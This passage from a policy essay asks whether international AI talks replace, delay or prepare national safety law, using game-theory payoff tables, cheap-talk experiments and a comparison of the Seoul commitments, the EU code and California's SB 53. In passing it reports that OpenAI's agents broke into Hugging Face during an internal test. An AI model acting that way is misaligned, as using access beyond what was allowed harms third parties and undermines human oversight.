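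Organisers have some practical ways to limit the disclosure of sensitive information. Schneider's imaginary crises let people discuss an accident without describing a real weapon, and the Singapore test steers researchers towards work that is safer to share. The London scientists also asked governments to design biological defence research so that it does not advance offensive capabilities. None of these measures removes the risk of disclosure, particularly when company researchers know details that would help a competitor. But specialists can discuss how to report an incident or state the uncertainty in a test result without revealing how to build a better model, and the planned US–China exchange on testing will need both.

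## Whether talks abroad replace, delay or prepare law at home

The scientists who met in London wanted legally binding thresholds for AI, and international talks could help or hinder their adoption. Opponents of national rules say a country that regulates before its rivals will fall behind, so international agreement has to come first. Some critics suspect that governments use talks to put off legislating. Supporters of the talks hope that negotiators will settle terms and standards that parliaments can later copy.

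### The argument that a national law helps rivals

The argument for waiting has four steps:

1. Safety rules slow down the developers that have to obey them.
2. Developers in countries without such rules will not slow down.
3. The country that leads in AI gains a large and lasting advantage.
4. A government should therefore not bind its own developers until its rivals agree to bind theirs.

President Trump holds a version of this view. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he resists anything that could hinder an industry he considers critical to global competition. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, as writing that a one-sided moratorium on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". OpenAI (2025) used similar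 reasoning against a patchwork of state laws, asking California's governor to imagine trying to win the Space Race while the state's aerospace companies faced separate rules in every state.

A simple game shows what the argument depends on. Two countries, A and B, each choose to restrain their developers or let them race. The payoffs are illustrative, and A's is listed first.

| | B restrains | B races |
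|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both restrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term that *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) applied to the AI companies.

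A promise of restraint changes nothing here, because it leaves every payoff as it was. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996), a survey of research on promises that don't themselves change payoffs, explains that nobody should believe a promise like this one, because the speaker has no reason to keep it and wants to be believed whether or not it is sincere.

A law can change the payoffs. Suppose both countries impose a penalty of 2 on racing. A country whose rival restrains now gets 2 by racing and 3 by restraining. If the rival races, the country gets −1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Restraint is better in both cases, so both countries restrain and get 3. Any penalty above 1 would have the same effect.

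If only A passes the law, A restrains itself while B still races. A's payoff falls to 0, from 1 when both were racing, and B gets 4. On these payoffs, opponents of unilateral regulation are right that A should not act alone. But the remedy is a law in both countries, and talks that produce only promises would leave both racing. The argument is therefore a poor defence of talks as a substitute for law.

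The two governments might still fail to legislate, since each would gain by promising a law and then not passing it. One solution is a statute that takes effect only when the rival's does. A government that passes one loses nothing if the other fails to follow, because both go on racing as before. Statutes are also public, so each government can read the other's, though it would still have to find out whether the other enforced it. But such a law might never take effect. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and it still has not, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

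### When a promise might be enough

The payoffs change if a race is dangerous enough to frighten the country that expects to win it.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each country now does best when both hold back, and racing is better only if the other side races. Economists call this an assurance game or stag hunt. If A thinks that B will hold back with probability *p*, A can expect 4*p* from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing. Restraint is the better choice if *p* is greater than 2/3. A government that puts the chance at 60 per cent will race, so talks that raised its estimate to 70 per cent could prevent a race without any law.

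In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann objected that promises should not help even in this game. A country that intends to race gets 3 if its rival restrains and 2 if its rival races, so it also gains by promising restraint. Honest and dishonest governments would therefore make the same promise, and their rivals should learn nothing from it. Farrell and Rabin accepted the force of this objection but suspected that talk would help a good deal in practice.

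Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested Aumann's objection on students in Barcelona, who played for small sums. In a game with the same two-thirds threshold, pairs reached the best outcome 21 per cent of the time without messages and 84 per cent of the time when one player first sent the other a written note saying what he or she intended to do. In a prisoner's dilemma, senders promised to cooperate in 71 of 90 pairings but kept their word in only 7 of those.

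Other results are less encouraging for diplomats. In a riskier version of the assurance game, Charness made senders choose their move before they wrote the note, and the success rate fell from 88 to 38 per cent. Governments are often in a similar position, since their developers are already training the next models when talks begin. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found that agreements of this kind were fragile in a game where both players sent messages, as governments do. According to Charness, players signalled the cooperative move 81 per cent of the time but made it only 42 per cent of the time, which was still more than the 19 per cent without messages.

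The students also found out after each round what the other player had done, but a government might not learn for months, if ever, that a rival had broken a promise about secret research.

### Which game fits AI

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma, because racing endangers the winner too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches the same conclusion after raising its estimate of the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, partly because cooperation might reduce the risk of military escalation. The higher estimate is reasonable, but a government that disagreed about this one number could face a prisoner's dilemma.

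In a model by Roussel and colleagues, two states decide whether to race or pause, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The result depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains, how bad a loss of control would be and how uncertain it is that anyone can build superintelligence. If the states fear defeat more than catastrophe, both race. If they fear catastrophe somewhat more, both pause provided they trust each other, and if they fear it enough, each pauses whatever the other does. In another case, the leader pauses and the weaker state races to overtake it, as opponents of a unilateral law predict.

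In the model, states that are nearly level face the most pressure to race. The United States and China may be nearly level. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, cites a Stanford University estimate that the best American AI system was 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. However, the United States has far more computing power, so its real lead may be larger. The model has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

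In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies but think their results might also apply to the US and China. Each company chooses how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. While the leading company is ahead of safety research, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If this risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind they mainly study. If it is high, the companies hold back without any law. In between, either outcome is possible.

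In the model, two evenly matched companies earn less by racing than by keeping pace with safety research once the risk of disaster exceeds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). Here *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of the top speed of development, *α* is how much a company's own progress raises its profits, and *β* is how much its rival's progress lowers them. If profits would grow by 20 per cent a year when both companies raced, and safety research moved at half the top speed of development, the threshold would be a risk of about 10 per cent a year. Governments should accept much less risk, because a disaster would harm a country beyond the loss of two companies' profits.

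Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress for a while, since a cheat can build a longer lead before its rival responds. This gives governments a reason to pass a law, before they reach an agreement, that requires developers to disclose the capabilities of models they use only internally. A government could then use these disclosures to show a rival that it was keeping its word. Doing so without giving away technical secrets would be difficult, but less difficult than halting development.

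Whether governments face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends largely on what they believe. Trump's remark that "whoever wins SI wins" expresses the belief behind the prisoner's dilemma, while researchers who fear losing control of AI describe something closer to an assurance game. The answer may also depend on what governments are negotiating. Neither Washington nor Beijing gains much when terrorists get hold of a dangerous model, so a promise to prevent that could hold without penalties, but both would be far more tempted to break a promise to train models more slowly.

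### Whether safety rules cost a country its lead

Both games assume that a country that obeys the rules falls behind. Most existing safety laws require much less than would cause that. A company needs some staff to publish a safety framework or report an incident within 15 days, but it does not have to stop training its models. If a developer would gain almost nothing by ignoring a rule, its foreign rivals gain almost nothing from being exempt.

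China's experience also counts against the first step of the argument. Hajdari reports that Chinese models must pass government safety and content reviews before release, and Chinese companies closed most of the performance gap with American ones under that system. The reviews do not cover changes made after release, and many Chinese developers lack the computing power for extensive safety training, so their burden may be lighter than a strict safety law would impose. Chinese companies might also have caught up sooner without the reviews. Still, requiring approval before release, which the White House has ruled out for American models, did not keep them from competing.

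The case for waiting is stronger when a law could stop development. The AI Kill Switch Act, a US House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). An American developer under such an order would have to pause while its Chinese competitors continued, but only until the emergency ended.

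### What AI companies and their staff asked for in 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the text and counts 1,224 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. By one rough estimate, the signatories included about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's AI staff. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

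The signatories accepted much of the case against acting alone, writing that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not ask for a domestic law or for anyone to slow down yet.

It is hard to see how those tools would work without one. An inspector confirming that a company had slowed down would need access to its training runs, and companies in the United States don't have to give it. Jason Wolfe, who signed the letter and works at OpenAI, wrote that the country should start with "stronger domestic transparency" about training and internal use. He added that transparency alone would not solve an international race, so he wanted work on verification to begin as well.

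OpenAI went further on 9 September, when it called for mandatory national safety rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, asked Congress to pass them before it adjourned. Lehane wanted common tests, independent assessments and clear rules for reporting incidents. Until Congress acted, OpenAI would support state laws, including some California bills that it had declined to endorse.

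Lehane also wrote that the country would have to set credible standards for itself before it could lead others, which reverses the order in which opponents of unilateral regulation want governments to act. He had made a similar case in July in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), which described federal legislation as a strong foundation for a US-led international framework.

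OpenAI has its own reasons to support these rules. A single national law would spare it from dealing with many different state laws, and a framework led by Washington would probably suit American companies. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of government intervention expect it to protect established companies. But OpenAI would have to obey the rules and would lose business if they gave China the lead in AI, so its support is decent evidence that moderate rules would not do that.

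Congress had not passed such a law by early December. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' new majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Democrats would still need Republican votes to override a presidential veto.

### The argument that talks give governments an excuse

This argument starts from voters' desire for governments to do something about AI. A summit looks like action and costs domestic companies very little, so a minister who does not want a law can answer demands for one by pointing to the talks. Because the talks can't finish until many governments agree, the minister can keep waiting more or less indefinitely.

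The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made a similar complaint in 2019, after serving on the European Commission's expert group on AI. He accused industry of "ethics washing", by which he meant cultivating debates about ethics to delay effective regulation. Talks between governments could serve the same purpose, although officials have more power than ethicists to turn what they discuss into rules.

Britain is the clearest case of a government citing international discussions as a reason to wait. In 2025 a minister wrote that AI legislation had to fit a global approach, but did not say what that approach would have to contain or when the government would go ahead without it. A minister who was really waiting for a result could have specified both.

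But the talks may not have caused the delay. That February, the Guardian had reported that ministers were holding back their AI bill partly to align with the Trump administration. If so, relations with Washington were the main obstacle, and the search for a global approach was a more respectable reason to give. Britain would probably have waited even without the summits.

A company can use the same excuse. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to California's governor asking the state to harmonise its rules with national and "emerging global" standards. The United States had no national standard for frontier AI, and governments had not agreed on a global one. California passed its law the following month anyway.

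The American federal government has so far justified not legislating by rejecting global governance and saying that regulation would help China, so it has not needed talks as an excuse. That could change if Congress sends Trump a safety bill in 2027. He could reply that he is already negotiating "joint guardrails" with Xi and that a law would weaken his position.

The European Union and China have both taken part in talks while making binding rules. EU governments gave their final approval to the AI Act on 21 May 2024, the same day that companies announced their safety promises in Seoul. Hajdari describes Chinese cooperation abroad as running "in parallel with, not instead of" China's work on its own standards. Talks seem to delay law mainly where a government already has other reasons to avoid legislating.

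### The argument that talks prepare law

Supporters of this argument say that legislators need clear terms and workable standards, and that talks can produce these sooner than a parliament can, making it easier for the parliament to act. Yoshua Bengio and Dan Hendrycks hoped that the Seoul promises would lead to regulation. Anthropic took a similar position at the time of the Paris summit, when it welcomed the companies' safety plans and said that governments needed to enforce transparency about them.

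Since then, the EU has adopted its code of practice for general-purpose models, and California has passed SB 53. Both closely resemble the Seoul text.

| Promise in Seoul, May 2024 | EU code of practice, July 2025 | California's SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Write one and give it to the EU's AI Office; publish a summary where necessary | Publish one and follow it |
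| Set thresholds for severe risk | Define measurable levels of risk | Describe thresholds for catastrophic risk |
| Explain how to keep risk below the thresholds | Reduce risk to an acceptable level | Describe how the company reduces risk |
| Do not develop or deploy a model that would exceed them | Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable | No equivalent |
| Protect the weights of unreleased models | Set a security goal and meet it | Describe the protections |
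| Explain how, if at all, outsiders check the work | Use independent evaluators, with exceptions | Describe any use of outside evaluators |
| Publish reasons for changing the approach | Record the reasons and inform the AI Office | Publish the reasons within 30 days |

California's SB 53 made some weak promises much stronger. When two companies revised their frameworks in 2025, nobody could make them explain why. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish its reasons by a fixed deadline and can be fined if it does not.

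Only the EU code retains the most demanding promise, which is not to go ahead with a model that is too dangerous. But SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so a company that includes this promise in its framework must keep it. This also gives cautious companies a reason to leave it out.

New York's RAISE Act is weaker evidence about Seoul because its final version follows California's law. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that both states require developers to publish a safety framework and system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and risks. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's law, which has no such ban. Lehane treats New York as proof that one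 state can adopt another's approach, and says Illinois has since added independent verification.

Similar wording does not prove that legislators took their ideas from Seoul. Anthropic had published its first framework in September 2023. In February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, a California senator introduced SB 1047, which already required developers to write a safety and security protocol. The governor vetoed it, and SB 53 was its successor. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 computing operations matches one in the executive order President Biden signed in October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit began. Much of the Californian law could therefore have existed without any international talks.

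The Seoul summit probably helped prepare domestic law by spreading the use of safety frameworks. California's legislators noted in SB 53's findings that major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily as an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently. It is easier to require something of companies that have already promised to do it. The link to the EU code is a little stronger, because the AI Act requires the AI Office to take international approaches into account when it helps draw up such codes.

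Legislators had to look elsewhere for the other parts of a safety law. The Seoul text did not require companies to report incidents to a regulator and set no penalties, and both the EU and California added these. The AI Kill Switch Act was a response more to an accident than to diplomacy, since its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill does not cover even that case well, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and the break-in began in an internal test.

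Ministers in Seoul planned common thresholds, which would have been a much clearer test of whether talks can prepare law, but governments never produced them. As a result, the EU code and SB 53 both leave developers to define their own. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate international standards into their frameworks, so if governments issued agreed thresholds as a standard, those developers would have to explain publicly how they used them, without California passing another law.
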